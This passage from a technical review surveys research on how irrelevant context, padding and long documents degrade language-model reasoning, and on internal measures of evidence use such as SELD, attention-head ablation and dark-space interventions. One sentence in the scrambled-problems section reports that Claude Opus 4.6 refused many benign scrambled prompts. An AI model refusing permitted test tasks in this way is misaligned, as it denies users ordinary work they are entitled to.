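Models that reason at length before answering are much harder to distract. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) filled up to 90% of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) with encyclopedia pages, news and financial statements, and asked a school mathematics question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 62.5 percentage points, while that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 3.6 (two problems out of 56). The prompt described the documents as potentially useful context, so some of GPT-4o's errors may have come from trying to use them.

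Rearranging a problem's text can also lower accuracy. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts. Among five open models, average accuracy losses reached 54%. A model can fail this test by unscrambling the text wrongly or by solving the problem wrongly, so the researchers also gave models several problems in a row in their original form and graded only the last. The open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, which suggests that a model's own finished work can act as irrelevant text.

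### Counting the distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that measures how errors increase as irrelevant text is added and where the reasoning goes wrong. Adding a single irrelevant sentence can't show either. A program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. The points needed for the answer form the solution path. The program then adds distractors, which are extra quantities that may depend on the solution path. Nothing on the path depends on them, so they can't change the answer, and the program can add exactly as many as the test requires.

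In one problem, an arts campus has 3 supermarkets of a certain chain. A science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the arts campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on an engineering campus. Another gives the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution, so it looks closely connected to the problem but isn't needed to solve it.

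The benchmark scores the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that include every necessary quantity and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models, with 100 problems for each combination of difficulty and number of distractors. On problems with five steps, Grok 3 Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

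Final-answer accuracy stayed higher and fell less. The researchers attribute this to the answer format, which the models had learned from five examples in the prompt. Guessing probably also helped. To keep the numbers small, the benchmark uses arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 4, so 4 × 4 equals 1. With only five possible answers, a solution with errors has about a one in five chance of ending on the right one.

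Yang, Huang and colleagues also fit a power law in which the error rate grows with the number of distractors, m, as m^δ. They report that δ for Grok 3 Beta rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. The second value does not match their data. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%.

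A smaller experiment shows more clearly where the reasoning goes wrong. The team trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems without distractors. The model then solved 82% of such problems, but only 36% of problems of the same kind with distractors added. With distractors, it chose a wrong reasoning path in 59% of problems, and followed the right path but made an arithmetic error in only about 5%. Some of the path errors may be skipped evidence, because a solution fails if it leaves out a quantity it needs. But it also fails if it includes one it doesn't need, and path accuracy doesn't separate these errors.

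Text that seems irrelevant can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the phrase, the model's top continuations included "Spanish". The added sentence did not contain the answer, but it made clear that the phrase called for the name of a language. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the right answer in most of the models tested.

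### Gains and losses that cancel

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on questions with and without meaningless text in front. They made ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long, from pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm". The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without pseudo-words and twice after each of the ten texts, so both conditions had 20 samples per question. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

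Let Δᵢ be a model's accuracy on question i with pseudo-words minus its accuracy on the same question without them. For N questions, the study reports three measures:

- average change = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N) / N;
- instability = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N;
- worst-tail degradation = the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

Suppose a test has ten questions. With pseudo-words, accuracy on one question falls from 90% to 40%, accuracy on another rises from 30% to 80%, and the other eight stay the same. The average change is zero, so the model looks robust by that measure. But instability is (50 + 50) / 10 = 10 percentage points, and worst-tail degradation is 50 percentage points, because the worst tenth of the test is the one question whose accuracy fell.

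Chance alone would produce some instability, because the measure counts differences in either direction. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts differs by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers without pseudo-words. They randomly draw two mock conditions from those answers, so that there is no real difference between them, compute the measures, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then subtract the average from the measured value. GPT-5.5's measured instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6% and its noise floor was 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%.

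The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, after this correction for the last two columns.

| Model | Largest change in overall accuracy (points) | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −5.9 | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
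| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6% | 34.4% |

Small changes in overall accuracy can hide large losses on some questions. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, but its worst tenth of questions lost 53.2 points on average. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, yet its worst tenth on GPQA lost 12.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6%, also on GPQA, but its overall accuracy rose by 8.5 points there, so comparing averages would have revealed the change.

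That worst tenth is only 19 questions, and selecting the largest losses tends to exaggerate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used half of the answers to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave a larger figure for Mistral, 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 75%. The measures could also miss some changes because Δᵢ averages over ten texts. If one text helps on a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel in the average.

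The affected questions differed from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. The changes were repeatable within each model, so noise doesn't explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's MMLU-Pro answers in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. A developer therefore can't use one list of fragile questions for every model. A model's uncertainty without pseudo-words only weakly predicted how much its accuracy on a question would change, with a correlation of 0.21, and barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

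Alam's results on financial filings may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, though they look like the opposite. Alam found that the larger models were unstable on the same items far more often than chance would predict, but measured instability by counting disagreements among repeated answers to one prompt. A hard question can cause those disagreements in any model. Zhang and colleagues measured how far accuracy shifts when the prompt changes. Models may find the same questions hard and still respond differently to the same meaningless text.

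Reasoning before answering made the models more stable. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 improved sharply from no reasoning to low effort, coming close to GPT-5.5. Raising the effort further did not steadily improve results, and performance on some questions still dropped a lot. The figures in the table therefore overstate the risk when these models are used with reasoning on. The study predates the models released in autumn 2026.

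Very little of this effect comes from skipped evidence. None of the four benchmarks supplies a document with the answer, and SimpleQA tests only what a model remembers. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly answered that Liverpool finished second in its Champions League group, but changed its answer to Napoli when the pseudo-words were added. It had no text about football to skip, so the pseudo-words had disturbed its recall.

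In the other benchmarks, the closest thing to evidence is the information in the question, which a model could overlook. An AI grader sorted the errors behind GPT-5.4's largest changes. Of the errors that the pseudo-words introduced on MMLU-Pro, 62% were slips in calculation or in choosing the final option, and only 6% came from answering a different question from the one asked, compared with 19% on Humanity's Last Exam. The pseudo-words also sometimes corrected such misreadings. When asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the pseudo-words and E with them.

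The study also has no paraphrase baseline, so its noise correction accounts only for chance. To test whether padding makes models skip evidence, a tester could add padding to questions that come with a passage and to the same questions without one. Suppose that accuracy falls from 90% to 80% with the passage and stays at 10% without it. The evidence lift then drops from 80 points to 70, which suggests that the model is using the passage less. If padding also caused many errors on questions the model had to answer from memory, the errors could have another cause.

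### Shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can make a model reason less, which can reduce the protection that extra reasoning offers. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models problems from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems, and from GPQA-Diamond. In one condition, they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", before the problem. The table compares this condition with the problem alone.

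| Model | Olympiad accuracy | Change in reasoning length | GPQA accuracy | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% → 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% → 82.6% | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% → 57.6% | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% → 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% → 89.6% | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% → 78.0% | −31% |

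Every model reasoned less, but how much accuracy fell varied widely. The study's largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after an unrelated question earlier in the conversation. Its accuracy fell by less than a point, so much of the reasoning it left out was evidently unnecessary. In a closer test of Gemma and gpt-oss on 30 olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

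The model shortened its reasoning mainly by checking its work less after it had found an answer. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens on average when it saw the problem alone, and after 698 with Shakespeare's text in front of it. It then wrote another 2,624 tokens in the first case and 1,677 in the second.

A shorter check might result from differences in the earlier reasoning, so Rodionov and colleagues held that reasoning fixed. They took Qwen3-32B's reasoning from runs with irrelevant text, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the ending again with varying amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often with the 16,000 tokens.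 This experiment changes only the text around the reasoning, unlike experiments that insert errors into the reasoning itself, so the difference must come from the added text.

Prompting the models to check their work recovered part of the lost accuracy. The team added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning that models had produced with Shakespeare's plays placed before the problems. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when the team removed them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B also improved, but it reached only 69.3% without the plays, compared with its original 74.5%.

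These failures are not skipped evidence either, because everything the model needed was in the problem, and Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that Qwen3-32B had misunderstood the task. The few times its reasoning mentioned the plays, it dismissed them as irrelevant. The result does suggest how skipping could become more common in long documents, since a model that checks its work less has fewer chances to notice a passage it overlooked. The experiment did not test this.

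### Facts hidden in long documents

Studies that hide invented facts in long documents are better at testing whether a model skips evidence, because the model can't know the answer without reading. In the largest, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran 172 billion tokens through 35 open models. A program filled a database with facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so the right answer to every question was known. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

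The title refers to fabrication, which Roig measures with questions about people, things or details that do not appear in the documents. The model should abstain, so any specific answer counts as fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.2% of these questions, and the median model to about a quarter. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's rate was 3.2%. At 200,000 tokens, every model's rate was at least 10%, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. The best of the 11 was Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, whose rate rose from 7.0% at the shortest length to 10.3% at the longest.

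These questions have no evidence to skip. Roig's grounding score comes closer to measuring skipped evidence, since it covers questions that a single document answers. Models with similar grounding scores can differ greatly in how often they invent answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 91% of the grounding questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the questions about missing information, and Llama to 50%.

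Grounding also gets worse as the input grows. GLM 4.6 correctly answered 95% of the grounding questions at 32,000 tokens but 58% at 200,000, even though the answers were in the input. The model may have missed some of them because it confused similar documents. The program writes every document from templates, so a longer input probably also contains more passages that resemble the right one.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili avoided that problem by planting invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's novels. They varied the length of the text and the position of the facts, and used GPT-5 mini to grade the answers. The table shows how often four models correctly reported facts that the text stated outright.

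| Model | Longest text (tokens) | Average over all lengths | At the longest length | At the longest length, told not to make things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Accuracy without the text should be near zero here, so accuracy with it is a fair estimate of how often a model used the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about a third of the facts in its longest text, which is the clearest case of skipped evidence among these experiments. Gemini made hardly any errors on a text almost six times as long, so length alone does not make a model skip evidence.

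Some models no longer miss facts placed in the middle of the input. Gemini and DeepSeek reported facts almost perfectly at every position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. On questions that required an inference from the planted facts, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle and recovered as they moved toward the end.

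Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text in various patterns. GPT-5 mini reported all ten when most were near the beginning or end, and none when they were clustered around the middle. The researchers calculate that chance would produce such a difference about once in 100,000 trials. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they all came from one quiz on one text, so a single general failure could have made them all wrong.

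The last column of the table shows a failure that depends on the instructions. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told GPT-5 mini to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text, its accuracy at the longest length fell from 89% to 72%, while its score for avoiding invented answers rose from 73% to 90%. They report that it often replied that it did not know. The facts were in the same places under both prompts, so the model could have reported many of those it now missed.

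## Measurements of probabilities and activity inside the model

A written answer shows only the last step of a model's computation, so it can stay the same even when the model reaches it differently. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The answer usually shows only the token with the highest probability. The full list of probabilities also shows which other answers came close, and researchers can check whether an edit to the context made those answers more or less likely.

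They can also measure the activity that produces those scores. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward blocks then process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of the model's parametric knowledge.

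Recording this activity yields correlations. If a head is more active when answers follow the text, it may be helping to produce those answers, or something else, such as an easy question, may cause both. Researchers can also intervene by changing the activity. If they switch off a head and the answer changes, the head affected that answer. Both methods need access to a model's weights or its full list of scores, which companies rarely offer for their best models. The results below all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, none of them released in autumn 2026.

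### How far the context moves the probabilities

Context attribution by ablation measures how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took this approach in *ContextCite* (2024). The tester fixes the answer that the model gave, removes part of the context, and measures how likely the same answer still is. For an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, an original context O and an edited context X, a simple version of the score is

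- answer-likelihood drop = average over i of [log P(aᵢ | O) − log P(aᵢ | X)].

Suppose a model gives "23" a probability of 90% with the whole staff handbook, 15% without the sentence on leave and 88% without a sentence on sick pay. The natural log probability drops by 1.79 and 0.02 respectively, so this score attributes the answer almost entirely to the leave sentence. The score is more sensitive than a behavioural deletion test because it would also detect a fall from 90% to 60%, even though the answer would still be 23. Like that test, it can miss evidence that appears more than once in the context.

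Belief-shift measures compare the model's probabilities for all possible answers, with and without the context. Du and colleagues proposed measures of this kind in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(w) is the probability of answer w with the context and q(w) its probability without it, then

- divergence = sum over w of p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)).

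If the handbook changes a model's probabilities from 10% on "23" and 90% on "25" to 90% on "23" and 10% on "25", the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero. Mutual information averages such divergences over many contexts, so it is high when the model's answer depends on the context.

A large shift shows that the text influenced the model, but not that it supported the answer. A shift of zero is also ambiguous, because if the model already gave 23 a probability near 1, the text could barely raise it. Both kinds of measure are interventions in which the tester changes the text and observes the effect, but neither shows which part of the model was responsible.

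### SELD and silent evidence loss

The answer-likelihood drop looks only at the answer the model gave, so it can miss an effect on the alternatives. *SELD*, a study from November 2026, looks at the alternatives too. By its definition, an edited context shows silent evidence loss for a given model and question if two conditions hold:

- the edit removed some of the evidence that supports the answer;
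- the model gives the same complete answer as before.

The answer doesn't have to be correct, and the remaining text may still be enough to answer the question. The definition therefore covers both models that keep their answer for a good reason and models that guess.

The study's detector, also called SELD, takes four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the original context, and the tester records the score of every token in the vocabulary at the first position of the answer.
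2. The tester does the same with the edited context.
3. From each list of scores, the tester subtracts that list's average.
4. The SELD score is one minus the correlation between the two lists.

If a and b are the lists after step 3, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries, then

- SELD = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

An invented example with a vocabulary of three words shows how it works. The model in this example favours 23 even from memory.

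| Context | Score of "23" | Score of "22" | Score of "25" | Probability of "23" | SELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full handbook | 8 | 4 | 0 | 98% | – |
| Leave sentence deleted | 8 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Sick-pay sentence deleted | 4 | 2 | 0 | 87% | 0 |

Subtracting the averages turns the first row into (4, 0, −4) and the second into (4, −4, 0). Multiplying these rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries of each row add up to 32, so the correlation is 16/32, or 0.5, and SELD is also 0.5. The third row becomes (2, 0, −2), which is half of the first, so its correlation with the first is 1 and SELD is 0. The model has become less confident, but the differences between the words' values keep the same proportions.

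The answer-likelihood drop ranks the two sentences in the wrong order in this example. It is zero when the leave sentence is deleted and 0.12 when the irrelevant sentence is deleted. The study's main baseline, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two sets of probabilities with their average, which gives the most weight to the most likely words. It also ranks the sentences in the wrong order, at 0.011 for the leave sentence and 0.027 for the irrelevant one.

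An identity explains the difference:

- ‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ × SELD.

The left side is the total change in the scores. On the right, the first term is the change in overall confidence and the second is the change in the pattern of preferences. SELD keeps only the change in the pattern. In the example, deleting the leave sentence gives 0 + 32, and deleting the sick-pay sentence gives 8 + 0.

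### Length-matched deletions

The study tested the detector on 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two benchmarks whose questions need facts from more than one passage. One edit deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence. The control edit deleted an unmarked sentence of the same length in tokens from the same paragraph. A method passes a pair if it gives the evidence deletion the higher score, so guessing would pass 50% of pairs.

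The experiments used four models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Mistral 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. In the data used to develop the method, 63% to 78% of pairs kept the same answer after both the evidence deletion and the control deletion, so comparing answers alone could not distinguish the two deletions in those pairs. In the main test, among pairs with unchanged answers, SELD identified the evidence deletion 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for Jensen–Shannon divergence and 53.9% for the answer-likelihood drop.

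SELD's lead over the best alternative is smaller than these figures suggest. A ranking program that used only the question and the deleted sentence, not the model under test, picked the evidence deletion 75.7% of the time. For the smallest model, SELD's advantage over that program was too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing only pairs with unchanged answers also disadvantages methods that rely on the answer.

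Still, the result shows that evidence can affect a model's computation without changing its answer. In one case, Olmo had to say whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. It answered "No" when it had the full text, when the sentence on Lang's birthplace was removed, and when an equally long sentence about an expedition was removed instead. SELD was nearly four times as high for the birthplace sentence as for the expedition sentence. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the evidence had no effect or that its effect was too small to produce a different answer.

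Most of this signal lies in tokens the model would almost never write. Excluding the 1,000 most likely tokens left the pass rate at about 82%, while using only the ten most likely lowered it to 73%. The same comparison on the final hidden states, before the model turns them into scores, gave 82.5%, so the signal is already present there.

Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 of the unchanged pairs, the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it. The model gave the correct answer without any context in only 87 of these pairs. Some of the other answers may have been wrong before the deletion, and some may have followed from the remaining text, since the annotators did not mark every sentence that could support an answer.

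SELD also worked on edits to text that a compression program had shortened. When the program kept half of the text, SELD identified the edit that removed evidence 83.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. But SELD cannot yet reliably detect lost evidence in a single document. When the study compared ordinary compressed texts by how much evidence each had kept, SELD and the baselines all performed close to chance. Those texts also differed in many other ways, which the paired test was designed to remove.

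### Memory heads and context heads

SELD shows that the evidence left a trace but doesn't identify which components carried it. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for those components in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both already old at the time. Its prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France. It used only countries whose capitals the model knew.

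The researchers first switched off parts of the model and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. Switching off feed-forward blocks changed it mainly in the early layers. Switching off attention changed it most in the middle and late layers, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They then blocked that token's access to particular words. In one case, the prompt contained a false sentence naming Rome as the capital of France, but GPT-2 XL was still going to answer "Paris". Blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. So the model was using "France" to recall the true capital, while "Rome" pulled it toward the false one.

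To find the heads involved, Jin and colleagues calculated how sensitive each answer was to small changes in each head's output. They used "memory heads" for those that mattered more for the remembered answer and "context heads" for those that mattered more for the answer in the text. This calculation only estimates a head's effect, so they also removed heads and observed the answers. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the use of memory from an average of 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

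One of their side experiments supports the earlier point that a model can choose a familiar answer without skipping the text. When the prompt gave both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. The blocking test indicated that it was now copying the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division between the two kinds of head does not hold when the prompt changes. They switched off heads in a small Gemma model when the prompt contradicted a known capital, either with a single false sentence or with a coherent passage that argued for the false answer. The table shows how the probability of the text's answer changed when they switched off each of the four heads that suppressed it most in the single-sentence test.

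| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

In the single-sentence test, all four behave as memory heads, because the text's answer becomes more likely without them. With the coherent passage, two of them turn out to be helping the text's answer. (The preprint labels the four "context heads". In the conference version, Li and colleagues call them "memory heads", which fits the numbers.)

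Their explanation is that a head's role depends on what the earlier layers pass to it. Switching off several heads together gave further evidence for this. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though switching off any one of the ten alone had raised it.

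These are interventions, so they show that the heads affect the answers. They also show that a fixed list of memory heads would be a poor way to detect skipped evidence, since activity in the same head can favour memory in one prompt and the text in another.

### Unfaithful responses and ReDeEP

Questions about capitals have one-word answers, but many errors occur inside longer responses. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied these with RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked statements that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. They measured two things as Llama 2 7B processed each response:

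- The external context score, calculated for each attention head, takes the tenth of the context tokens that the head attends to most. It measures how similar their final hidden states are to that of the token being generated.
- The parametric knowledge score, calculated for each feed-forward block, converts the hidden state into word probabilities before and after the block and measures how far the block moved them.

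In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for accurate responses than for responses with marked errors. The feed-forward blocks in later layers had higher knowledge scores for responses with errors. These results fit the idea that the model neglected the text and relied on its memory, but both are correlations. An unsupported statement also resembles the source less than a supported one does, which could lower the context score in almost every head, whatever caused the error.

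Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of copying heads, which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to, and amplified the later feed-forward blocks whose scores were most closely linked to errors. Both changes lowered the probability of the text of accurate responses more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. The model therefore needs these components to write accurate responses. This doesn't show that they caused the errors people had marked, since accurate responses could depend on a component that played no part in those errors. Repairing the errors would be better evidence, and Sun and colleagues also report that strengthening the heads and weakening the blocks made Llama models more truthful.

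The study's analysis also suggests that the heads usually attended to the right part of the text and that the model lost the information later in the computation. If so, an attention map would highlight the evidence even when the evidence did not affect the answer.

### Directions that barely affect the next word

ReDeEP converts hidden states into word probabilities, so it misses whatever has little effect on those probabilities. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) examines this missing part. At its last step, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token. Some directions in the hidden state hardly change any score. Earlier researchers called the 5% of directions with the least effect the "dark space" and linked it mainly to the first token of a text, so Kuleshova and colleagues left that token alone and changed the others.

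They began with strings of 64 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. A model normally predicts the repeat almost perfectly, and it has to copy from the context because it can't have memorized a random string. When they exchanged the dark parts of the hidden states between strings, Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell almost to zero in many layers. As a control, they exchanged other directions that damaged predictions of ordinary text by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

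The next test used passages containing a false fact, as in the knowledge-conflict experiments, and yes-or-no questions that the model had to answer from memory. The researchers shuffled the dark parts among each prompt's tokens in four layers. The table shows how often the model gave the target answer a higher probability than the alternative. The target was the passage's answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the others.

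| Test | Qwen3-8B: unchanged / dark space shuffled / control | Llama 3.1 8B: unchanged / dark space shuffled / control |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 88% / 22% / 81% | 83% / 65% / 87% |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 98% / 54% / 99% | 96% / 92% / 96% |
| Cities (memory) | 100% / 99% / 83% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Sports (memory) | 95% / 93% / 81% | 95% / 94% / 95% |
| Celebrity (memory) | 96% / 95% / 80% | 96% / 95% / 96% |

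In Qwen, the intervention greatly reduced the model's use of the passage and barely affected recall. The control did the opposite, so the dark-space result doesn't simply reflect general damage. In Llama, the effect was clear on only one of the two passage tests.

When the passage lost its influence, the remembered answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated answer that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory, and by almost the same amount. A model that stops using its evidence therefore does not always rely more on memory. It may instead become more likely to give any answer that sounds plausible.

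Scaling the dark part up made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama this worked only for small changes. Scaling it down made them follow the passage less often. These interventions are the strongest evidence in the study that the dark space helps a model use its context.

DarkLens, the detector built on this finding, relies on correlation. It combines the share of the hidden state that lies in the dark space with ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score. On one set of long answers, it ranked a response with errors above one without them 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 72% for ReDeEP and 50% for guessing. But a much simpler method, based only on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, reached 67% to 75%. A direction can strongly affect context use when researchers intervene on it and still be a mediocre guide to whether a particular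 answer is faithful.

### When evidence is present but too weak

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured how much of an attention head's output comes from the evidence. A head's output is a sum over earlier tokens, so they could pick out the terms that belong to the evidence:

- evidence contribution = sum over evidence tokens of (attention weight × information carried from the token).

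They could then weaken this contribution or add more of it without changing or shortening the prompt.

The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had correctly stated a fact from the text, removing the evidence's contribution changed the chosen token in 44% to 88% of cases, while removing the contribution of other text changed it in 0% to 4%. The models had evidently used the evidence for many of these facts.

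Chen and colleagues tested amplification on real errors from RAGTruth by having the models continue each response from just before the wrong fact. Without amplification, 29% of the continuations stated the fact that the text supported. Adding four times the evidence contribution raised this to 58%, while adding a random change of the same size gave 25%.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies for one form of skipping, where the sentence is in the prompt but has no effect on the answer. In some of the errors, the evidence was already moving the model toward the right fact, but not enough to outweigh the alternative. Amplification did not correct the other errors, perhaps because the evidence's influence was too weak to outweigh the alternative even when amplified, or because the model had not extracted the right information from it.

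### Questions that need two passages

In the same study, Chen and colleagues used questions from the MuSiQue benchmark that need two passages. In the earlier example of Maria's leave, the page that lists her grade is the linking passage, and the page that gives the leave for that grade supplies the answer. The researchers measured the margin between the correct answer and a rival on a logarithmic scale, where a loss of one unit divides the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 2.7.

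| Change | Loss of margin: Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking passage deleted from the prompt | 1.98 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Answer passage deleted from the prompt | 5.82 | 5.46 | 4.50 |
| Linking passage's contribution weakened at the answer | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Answer passage's contribution weakened at the answer | 4.68 | 3.48 | 3.42 |

Deleting either passage hurt performance, so the models used both. When they answered, though, they drew almost entirely on the passage that stated the final fact in the reasoning (not necessarily the last passage in the prompt). The linking passage probably contributed earlier, by helping the model identify which fact it needed. A tester who measured contributions only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the models had skipped the linking passage.

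Even when the passages lacked the evidence, the models preferred the correct answer to its rival in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 83% to 98% when the evidence was present. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so memory or other clues accounted for part of their success.

In a further test, two sources in the prompt gave different answers, and the prompt told the models to trust one of them as primary. Weakening the primary source lowered the margin of its answer by 5.1 to 6.4 units, a large effect on the models' probabilities. Yet the models preferred that source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases, not far above the 20% to 26% when they were given neither claim.

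## What written reasoning and citations reveal about evidence use

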